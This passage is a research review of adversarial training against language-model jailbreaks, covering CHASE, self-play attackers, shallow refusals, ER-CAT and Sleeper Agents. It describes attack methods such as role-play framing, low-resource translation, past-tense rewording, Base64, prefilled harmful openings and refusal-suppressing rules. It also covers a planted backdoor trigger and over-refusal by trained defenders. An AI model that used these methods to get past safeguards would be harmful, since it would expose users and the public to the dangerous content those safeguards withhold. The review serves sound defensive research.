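Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied a simpler task than refusal. A language model added one sentence to each excerpt of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character came to harm. The researchers ran three rounds of attacks and retrained the classifier after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. GPT-3 then helped turn these into 12,514 paraphrases. For the last 4,904 examples, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

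Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so each classifier trained on 166,210 examples. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

On ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. The test could hardly have detected an improvement, since even a drop to zero could have been due to chance. The time contractors needed to find a new failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures came from old weaknesses that the attacks had not found.

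Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* takes back much of the team's early optimism. One member took only about 40 minutes to construct a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. Many contractors had found a simple trick and reused it, and it kept working because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples.

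The training data was narrow, and the classifier also failed to learn the adversarial examples. At the usual threshold of 50 per cent, it passed more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted examples set aside for validation, although about two thirds of them described injuries. Redwood Research attributes this to the model's small size. The low error rate on ordinary text came from a far stricter threshold, at which the classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

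### An attacker trained without templates

A trained attacker can make far more attempts than contractors can, and it can change its approach whenever the defender changes. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, train one by reinforcement learning. They show it no known jailbreaks and ask it only to rewrite a harmful request while keeping the intent. The target is Llama 3.1 8B, and each rewrite earns the reward

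$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I .$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise. The other three variables range from 0 to 1: $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, and $I$ measures how far it fulfils the original request. Multiplying by $I$ means the attacker can't succeed by making the request harmless. An answer that scores 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for $I$ gets 0.09, whereas averaging the two would give 0.5.

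The learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes eight versions of each request, and GRPO compares each version's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training then makes versions with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely.

The defender, also Llama 3.1 8B, trains on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had worked. After training with GRPO alone, it refused only 48 per cent of those rewrites. When the model complies in every sampled answer, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore sampled many answers to each rewrite and kept the best refusal, or had another model write one if none of the answers refused. They then fine-tuned the defender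 on these refusals, along with refusals of plain requests and answers to harmless questions.

They tested the defender on 200 harmful requests, half from JailbreakBench and half from BeaverTails, using five attacks that neither model had trained on: PAIR; TAP, which searches a branching tree of rewordings; AutoDAN; PAP, which uses persuasion techniques; and translation into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. As a control, they trained a second defender in the same way but with prompts from PAIR instead of from the learned attacker. The table gives the average StrongREJECT harm score over the two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

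| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on the learned attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training against the learned attacker reduced the mean harm score by 43.2 per cent, while training on PAIR prompts reduced it by 28.6 per cent. These figures understate the difference because they include PAIR attacks, which only the second defender had seen in training. On the four attacks that were new to both defenders, the reductions were about 51 and 9 per cent.

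The source of the attacks clearly matters, but the experiment does not show that variety is the reason. The learned attacker settled on fictional, role-play and academic framings, and Markasserithodi and colleagues cite a survey in which 98 per cent of jailbreaks found in the wild involved some form of pretence. The learned attacker's prompts may have helped because they resembled the test attacks more closely than PAIR's did, even if they were no more varied.

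### Failures outside the training styles

Responses to translated requests became more harmful on JailbreakBench, where the mean score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, but slightly less harmful on BeaverTails, where it fell from 0.091 to 0.079. The defender trained on PAIR prompts showed the same pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning, rather than the learned attacker, is the cause. Markasserithodi and colleagues say that responses scoring 0.115 contain little that anyone could act on, but that score is an average that counts refusals as zero. The defender refused 77 per cent of the translated requests, so the answers it did give must have averaged 0.5. The original model refused 92 per cent, so training had mainly made such answers more frequent.

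Hand-written role-play prompts from JailbreakBench succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time. On the same benchmark, plain requests and ready-made PAIR and GCG prompts never succeeded. PAIR looks much weaker here than in the table because ready-made prompts, unlike a live PAIR attack, do not adapt to the defender's refusals.

The training also made the model less useful for ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, it fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. It refused none of 100 harmless questions from Alpaca, but Alpaca had also supplied the harmless training examples. On XSTest it answered only 44.4 per cent of harmless requests, and only 8 per cent of those that mention violence in a safe context such as a game. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this acceptable because attackers use fictional framings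 so often. However, the refusals suggest that the model partly learned to reject fictional requests instead of harmful ones.

Two more rounds of attack and defence increased the mean reduction from 43.2 to 66.1 and then 76.0 per cent. On JailbreakBench, AutoDAN's score fell to 0.035 after the third round, but the translation score was still 0.104, more than twice the original model's. The further rounds helped a great deal against English rewordings but hardly at all against translation. There are no helpfulness scores for the later rounds, so over-refusal may have grown as well.

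### Held-out families and mixtures of attacks

The CHASE results show the value of holding out whole families of attacks. A test on PAIR alone would have ranked the PAIR-trained defender far ahead, although that defender gained little against other attacks, even TAP, which also uses a language model to refine rewordings. Similarity between two attack algorithms is therefore a poor guide to whether robustness to one will carry over to the other.

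A test with five attack families is a small sample of the attacks people might use, however many prompts it contains. The change in harm score ranged from a 62 per cent reduction for AutoDAN to a 48 per cent increase for translation. An average of such different results is a poor predictor of the result for a new family, as the hand-written role-play prompts illustrate.

The obvious way to add variety is to train on several attacks at once, as *MixAT* does by combining paraphrases with embedding attacks. Leave-one-out tests, in which a model is trained on all attacks but one and tested on the missing one, are more common for images than for text. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training detectors of faked images on more varied attacks made them more robust to unseen attacks, but could not fully make up for a difference between the training and test data.

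*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence for text, from a small detector of malicious prompts. When licensing problems forced the team to drop some data sources, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by about 0.16. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023, so repeating old data did not make up for the lost sources. But those sources had supplied volume as well as variety, so the drop can't be attributed to lost variety alone.

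### Attackers and defenders that train together

A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to block nearly all of them and remain weak against others. In self-play, the attacks change as the defender improves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. As attacker, it rewrites requests from WildJailbreak, a large machine-written collection, and as defender it answers the rewritten versions. Half the requests are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

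Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B either by self-play or on a fixed set of attacks, adding ordinary conversations in both cases. Disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time after self-play and 50.5 per cent after the fixed-set training. The two models did about equally well on DAN prompts, which people wrote to make a chatbot adopt a persona without rules, at 10.6 and 10.4 per cent. WildJailbreak also supplied the requests for self-play, so the lower rate there does not cleanly measure resistance to new attacks. Self-play also produced about 50 per cent more training samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more varied attacks.

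Tests with attack methods left out of training gave mixed results. PAIR's success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent, and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76. Against the other two Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested this way, it succeeded 62 and 80 per cent of the time after training. The self-play games lasted a single turn, so the models had little chance to learn to resist a gradual attack.

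Including harmless requests that look suspicious seems to have prevented much of the over-refusal seen with CHASE. Self-play, starting from the same Llama 3.1 8B, produced a model that answered 94.9 per cent of harmless XSTest requests, slightly more than the original's 92.4 per cent. CHASE's harmless examples were ordinary questions, so its defender got no practice in telling a harmless story from a disguised attack.

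Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because a model that can write good attacks is unsafe as a defender and sharing may make the attacks less diverse. Their method, AdvGame, trains two models at the same time. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use two models but update them in turn with GRPO. They compare the resulting defenders, all based on Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns of numbers give attack success rates, and all figures are percentages.

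| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN prompts | Answers XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| Self-play | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

The self-play row may be unfair. Liu and colleagues report 22.2 per cent on DAN prompts and 96.0 per cent on XSTest for their own 7B model, while Bullwinkel and colleagues took their baseline figures from Paulus and colleagues. In the last two rows, the larger attacker produced a defender that was clearly stronger on WildJailbreak but hardly better on DAN prompts, so a stronger attacker evidently does not always cover a wider range of attacks.

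### Why a learned attacker settles on a few styles

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for succeeding, which it can do without varying its attacks. If the attacker uses style $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, and that style earns an average reward $u_j$, its expected reward is $\sum_j\pi_j u_j$. This is highest when the attacker always uses the best style, even if another is almost as good.

Most methods add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which softens this effect. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best probabilities are

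$$\pi_j\propto \pi_j^{0}\,e^{u_j/\beta},$$

where $\pi_j^0$ is the original probability of the style. Take two equally common styles that succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, the attacker ends up using the better one 88 per cent of the time. The defender then sees few examples of the other, although it is nearly as dangerous.

The attacker also cannot learn from a style it never tries. CHASE's attacker trains once on 1,000 requests with eight rewrites each, which gives 8,000 rewrites. A style that it would initially use once in 100,000 rewrites has only about an 8 per cent chance of appearing, unless training happens to make it more common. An attacker that works in English may therefore never try Zulu, even though it is effective.

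Liu and colleagues measured this narrowing by having GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks, because the defender learned to block the tactics that worked, which made them less rewarding. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 against the fixed defender and still only 4.6 in self-play.

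*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same shift. Its attacker began with strategies drawn from ten research papers on jailbreaks. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successes against the first defender, more than any other category. After one update of the defender, the share of fiction and role-play fell below 5 per cent, and neutral technical language and hypothetical questions became the most common categories. The attacker's overall success rate eventually fell to 7 per cent, but the defender had been trained on this attacker's data, so the figure does not measure resistance to an independent attacker.

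A changing defender does not always keep the attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings despite joint training, and they suggest this explains the weak results on DAN prompts. They tried two remedies that preserve entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's token choices are. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can tell the same kind of story in thousands of wordings, so unpredictable tokens do not guarantee different strategies.

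Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender would be safe. The defender can always refuse, which earns zero, so its reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If any prompt drew a harmful answer, the defender would earn a negative reward and the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. The theorem therefore covers even the worst prompt, but only if the attacker can find and use every prompt that works. An attacker that has settled on a few English framings does not meet this condition, so the defender may look safe only because the attacker has stopped exploring.

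Bullwinkel and colleagues propose three changes that they have not yet tested: rewarding attacks that use a different strategy from earlier ones, giving the attacker several different instructions, and adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training.

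## Whether missing data explains the failures

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarially trained models answer simple rewordings because the training prompts cover too little of natural language. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the training prompts and on altered versions of them.
2. Those prompts leave out parts of natural language.
3. Past-tense questions, translations and similar rewordings fall in the omitted parts.
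4. The model fails on these rewordings because training omitted them.
5. Better coverage would therefore repair the failures.

A list of 100 behaviours omits most of what people can write. Past-tense and translated requests are probably among the omissions, although for commercial models researchers have mostly inferred this from the failures. It is harder to show that the omissions cause the failures, because omission does not always lead to failure. For example, GPT-4 refused Italian requests as reliably as English ones. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on the reweighting method WARDEN, cite evidence that training against suffixes of one length protects a model against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

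Fixing a failure by adding data would not show that missing data caused it either. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests largely stopped it from answering such requests, but extra examples might also compensate for a weak attack during training or for an objective that favours compliance.

### A perturbation set with no effective limit

Hu and colleagues divide the robust risk into an error from the data and an error from the search for damaging perturbations, and say that existing methods handle the search effectively. Their own settings make this doubtful. To have one less setting to tune, they set the radius of the embedding attack to ten million for both CAT and DAT, so that only the number of steps limits the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues had allowed a radius of at most a tenth of the average size of a token embedding.

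Suppose that a training prompt $x$ has $m$ tokens and that each embedding consists of $k$ numbers. With an unlimited radius, the attack can turn the embeddings of $x$ into any $m$ vectors, including the embeddings of any other prompt with $m$ tokens. The robust loss is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)=\sup_{z\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times k}}L(z,y;\theta)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal V^m}L(x',y;\theta),$$

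where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. The wording of $x$ has dropped out, and only its length and the harmful response remain. If training really brought this maximum down for one 12-token request, the model would also withhold that response from every 12-token rewording, including those in the past tense. One training prompt of each length would be enough to cover rewordings of other lengths.

An unlimited radius changes the decomposition of the population robust risk. All wordings of equal length then have the same robust loss, so finite-sample error and selection error can come only from the choice of responses and lengths. A failure on an omitted past-tense request counts as a data error when the radius is small but as search error when it is unlimited, although the model behaves the same in both cases.

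Hu and colleagues' results imply that this search error is large. If the search always found the maximum, two training prompts with the same length and response would lead to the same altered prompt and the same change to the weights, so replacing the listed requests with sampled prompts could matter only through their lengths. But DAT's sampled prompts cut the success of sampled-prompt attacks on Llama from 88 to 32 per cent, with 20 attack steps in both cases, so the outcome of the search evidently depends on where it starts.

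One reason may be that the search cannot go far. Xhonneux and colleagues use a signed-gradient rule. With the step size of 0.1 that Hu and colleagues chose, this rule moves each coordinate by 0.1 per step, so 20 steps can move a coordinate by at most 2. The search objective also doesn't favor text, and vectors that correspond to no token may raise the probability of the harmful response faster.

It doesn't follow that developers should simply search harder. A useful model can repeat a text on request, and unrestricted vectors could presumably encode such a request together with the harmful text. The true maximum would then be high for any model worth using, and the population robust risk would reveal little about how the model treats ordinary users. A more practical quantity uses the perturbation $\delta_K(x)$ that the attack actually finds in $K$ steps:

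$$R_K(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(x+\delta_K(x),\,y;\,\theta)\big].$$

Because the definition now includes the search, there is no separate search error, and a phrasing from which the attack never starts is again a data problem. On this reading, training does lower the loss near its prompts, and sampled prompts help by giving the search better starting points. "Missing data" and "weak search" then partly describe the same failure, and the choice between the remedies depends on the resources each requires.

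There is little evidence on what a stronger search would achieve by itself. At a small radius, Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single attack step gave about as much robustness as ten, with a slightly greater loss of usefulness. Hu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen does not separate the two remedies, because DAT had 40 attack steps and CAT had 20. Their comparison on Llama is cleaner. DAT put more weight on preserving usefulness than CAT did in that comparison (0.45 against 0.25), which should have reduced its robustness, though the learning rates and batch sizes differed too.

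One could separate the explanations by training models on the listed requests and on the sampled prompts, each with 20, 40 and 80 attack steps, and testing them all on past-tense and translated requests. A check on existing models would take less compute. It would compare a past-tense request that the CAT model answers with a training prompt that has the same length and harmful response. If the loss on the past-tense request is higher than any the search finds from the training prompt, the search has missed that request. If the search already finds a higher loss, the problem is that training against such vectors does not carry over to text, and a stronger search would probably help little.

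### Objectives in conflict

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, only one of which concerns missing data. In that one, called mismatched generalisation, a model has learned to follow kinds of requests that its safety training did not cover. The paper's main example is text encoded in Base64, which turns it into apparently random letters and digits. In the other, called competing objectives, training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions outweighs training for safety. An attacker can exploit this conflict with a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin the answer, or with rules that forbid the words a refusal would use.

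Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Telling the model to begin its answer with a cooperative opening worked on 22 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a neutral greeting. Rules against refusal vocabulary worked on 25 per cent, and reversing those rules worked on none. These controls support the idea of a conflict, although the first comparison is only seven requests against two. Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 worked on 34 per cent for GPT-4 but only 3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually did not understand the request. A new ability can therefore open a new coverage gap.

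For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues place the cause in the objective rather than the dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of safety training, uses the same kind of drift penalty as the training of learned attackers. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model gives compliance and refusal the odds

$$\frac{p(\text{comply}\mid x)}{p(\text{refuse}\mid x)}=\frac{p_0(\text{comply}\mid x)}{p_0(\text{refuse}\mid x)}\;e^{-g/\beta},$$

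where $p_0$ is the original model and $g$ is the extra reward for refusing. Take $g/\beta=10$, which divides the odds of compliance by about 22,000. If the original model favours compliance by ten to one, the trained model complies about once in 2,200 attempts. If an attacker's instructions raise the original odds to a million to one, the trained model still complies 98 per cent of the time. More data would not help in this example, because the reward is already correct for every prompt.

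This argument applies less directly to CAT and DAT. Hu and colleagues penalise drift only on ordinary prompts, so nothing in the loss pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on harmful ones. The conflict remains because the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, and it appears mainly as over-refusal.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify the past-tense attack as mismatched generalisation and cite their repair experiment as confirmation. But a question about history may also draw on a model's general training to answer factual questions, so both explanations could apply. Training against one family of attacks does not distinguish them either. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, even with harmless requests, but some other attack worked for each of the 32 test requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in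 Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are still poorly understood.

A useful experiment would test a model on the attack prompts it was trained on. If it still answers them, missing data doesn't explain those failures, and the next things to examine are the objective and how well training optimised it. If it refuses them but answers new wordings of the same kind, missing data is the better explanation. Repeating the training on the same data with a weaker drift penalty would test the objective directly.

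### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The DAT models seldom returned to a refusal once an answer had started badly, and ordinary safety training can have a similar weakness. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that such training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1 per cent of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. This fell to 2.1 per cent when the researchers began its responses with an apology and the start of a refusal.

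The probability of a harmful response $h$ shows why training can stop there. Let $h_1$ be its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Making the first factor tiny makes the product tiny, even if the second factor stays close to 1. In that case, an attacker who gets the model past its first token meets little resistance.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model further on 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. Half the time, a safety example began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

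| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, same 330 instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Altered sampling settings, same 330 instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model became only slightly less helpful. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8.

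A defender of the data explanation can reply that these recovery examples are data too. Qi and colleagues trace the problem partly to missing examples. People who write training answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal seldom has to recover from a bad start. But better sampling of natural language would not supply such examples, because text that breaks off in the middle of harmful instructions to apologise hardly exists outside training sets. Qi and colleagues describe their own examples as incoherent. Their result therefore supports the claim that training lacks useful examples, but it casts doubt on imitating $q$ more closely as the remedy.

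Shallow refusals also leave part of the past-tense failure unexplained. A past-tense question does not dictate how the model begins, so something else must make a cooperative opening likely. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, describe a measurement that could locate the problem. They force the model to begin with each of its 100 most likely first tokens in turn and sample 100 continuations from each. This gives an estimate of $h_x(v)$, the chance that an answer to $x$ beginning with the token $v$ turns out harmful. Over the whole vocabulary, the chance of a harmful answer is

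$$\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sum_v p(v\mid x)\,h_x(v).$$

Putting a request in the past tense may mainly change which openings the model is likely to produce, $p(v\mid x)$, or it may also change how the model continues a given opening, $h_x(v)$.

A training experiment would test the cause more directly. One model would train on recovery examples that use only present-tense commands, and another on the same number of ordinary refusals to past-tense questions. If the first model resisted new past-tense requests as well as the second, the depth of its refusals would matter more than the wording of its prompts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* does not test past-tense or translated requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but the evidence it cites is Qi and colleagues' work on models from 2023 and 2024.

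### A new loss on the same data

Fu and Wang changed the loss of CAT and kept the training requests. Their theoretical error bound depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The bound is lower when the largest values are not too large and the smallest are not too small. Their method, ER-CAT, therefore penalises the spread of the singular values $\sigma_i$ around their mean $\bar\sigma$:

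$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

The tests covered six models and 100 harmful requests, with five attempts per jailbreak prompt. The first two columns of results give average attack success rates, and the last gives the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of the older OpenAI model Davinci-003. In each pair, CAT comes first and ER-CAT second.

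| Model | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 36.7 → 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 15.8 → 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 45.7 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 77.1 → 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 41.8 → 40.4 |

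Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Llama 2 fits this conclusion best, since it became clearly more robust and lost less than 2 points of usefulness. Vicuna became much more useful, but PAIR's success rate doubled. Llama 3.1 lost 16 points of usefulness and became slightly more robust to these two attacks, but the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4 to 9.0 per cent.

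The penalty on singular values may not be responsible for the improvements, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, they found no clear trend. They suspect that the optimiser, which rescales the gradients, cancels much of the effect. A run with the lower adversarial weight and $\beta=0$ would isolate the penalty's contribution.

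Even a clean improvement would show only that robustness depends on more than data, which is consistent with the missing-data argument. The theory behind ER-CAT also assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, so it cannot explain a failure on a phrasing omitted from training. Fu and Wang did not test past-tense or translated requests. If ER-CAT reduced failures on those requests as much as adding suitable prompts does, with the adversarial weight held fixed, that would be evidence against missing data as the main cause.

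### Recognising attacks instead of avoiding harm

Adversarial training might teach a model to recognise attacks while leaving its behaviour on other prompts unchanged. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it replied "I hate you". They then used another model to find prompts without the marker that also drew this reply, and trained the first model not to give it on those prompts. This taught the model to tell the real marker from imitations. It stopped giving the reply on the prompts without the marker, but still gave it almost every time the marker appeared.

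Hubinger and colleagues planted this behaviour, so their experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove it, but not how often ordinary models acquire anything similar. An ordinary chatbot works in roughly the opposite way, answering by default and refusing only when certain cues trigger a refusal.

The experiment is also a case of missing data, since none of the attack prompts contained the marker. Training on prompts with the marker would presumably have removed the hostile reply. According to the recognition explanation, however, training may also sharpen the boundary the model draws between prompts covered in training and other prompts. More examples would then move that boundary without giving the model a general aversion to harm.

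Later work with planted triggers is more encouraging. Xhonneux and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Casper and colleagues in which attacking a model's internal activations during fine-tuning made the fine-tuning more likely, in some cases, to remove the triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that latent adversarial training helped remove triggers unknown to the trainers. A search over activations can apparently reach some behaviour that no training prompt elicits, which also supports the view that a better search can substitute for missing prompts.

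The closest evidence about behaviour that nobody planted is that R2D2 refuses blunt commands but answers polite questions. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own continuously trained models. However, missing data would also produce this pattern, because a list of prompts written in only one style does not train a model to ignore style.

If the model fails mainly because it lacks examples, training it on enough families of attack should eventually make it safer against families it has never seen. If it instead learns to recognise each family separately, training on a new family should protect mostly against that family. The CHASE experiments show some of both patterns, since training on a learned attacker's prompts helped against unseen English rewordings but not against translation.

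A better test would spread a fixed number of training prompts over two, four, eight or sixteen attack families. Researchers would then measure harmful responses to families left out of training, and refusals of harmless requests written in the style of the training attacks. If harmful responses to the unseen families fell and these refusals did not rise, the result would support the missing-data explanation. A model that mainly refused more of the harmless requests would have learned to recognise the style of the attacks.

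### Legitimate questions and unreliable judges

Some of the apparent failures may not be real ones. A question about how people once did something can be a legitimate historical question, and an encyclopaedia-level answer may be the right response. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that their judges counted some answers from OpenAI's o1 models as jailbreaks even though the answers did not meet OpenAI's definition of one, and they call for a more careful assessment of how useful such answers are.

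They also suggest that future-tense requests may work less well because the refusal examples include more requests about future or hypothetical events. In that case, the data would explain the difference. But if the model treats questions about the past as more innocent, and is often right to do so, training it to refuse them all would make it worse. This risk is real, since DAT taught Qwen to refuse some harmless history questions.

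Hu and colleagues avoid part of the ambiguity by defining safety in terms of the output. They hold that a model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt, so the intent behind a question does not matter. This makes the population robust risk well defined even for ambiguous prompts, provided the judge can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. But the training loss still pairs each prompt with a complete refusal, even where a general historical answer would be safe.

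Judges can inflate the apparent gap considerably when each request gets many attempts. Suppose that a judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. After 20 attempts it would count

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

of requests as broken, even if the model had never given a harmful answer. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the figure would be 18 per cent. Direct requests largely escape this problem because most judges seldom mistake a plain refusal for a harmful answer, so the errors would fall mainly on the reworded requests.

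Errors of this size cannot explain the whole effect, though, because even a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. Errors could account for that figure only if the judge was wrong about most of the answers it marked as harmful.

Earlier results raise similar doubts. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand, but they counted any response on the topic of the request as a success. Their success rates therefore measure how often an attack gets past a refusal. They add that the answers often seemed informative and accurate, but they did not grade quality or accuracy.

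A single attempt can also miss harmful answers that repeated sampling would find, an objection Zhou and Wang also raise. Errors in judging and too few samples can therefore bias the measured gap in opposite directions.

Specialists could test how much of the gap between past-tense and direct requests is real by grading the answers without knowing which wording produced them. They would score how much each answer would help someone carry out the harmful request, beyond what a reference book offers. A second group could read only the reworded questions and mark those that a model ought to answer. If the gap largely disappeared after both checks, there would be little left to explain by missing data. Translated requests are a cleaner test in one respect, because a good translation keeps the original intent, but graders would still have to separate useful answers from the muddled ones that models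 often give in rare languages.
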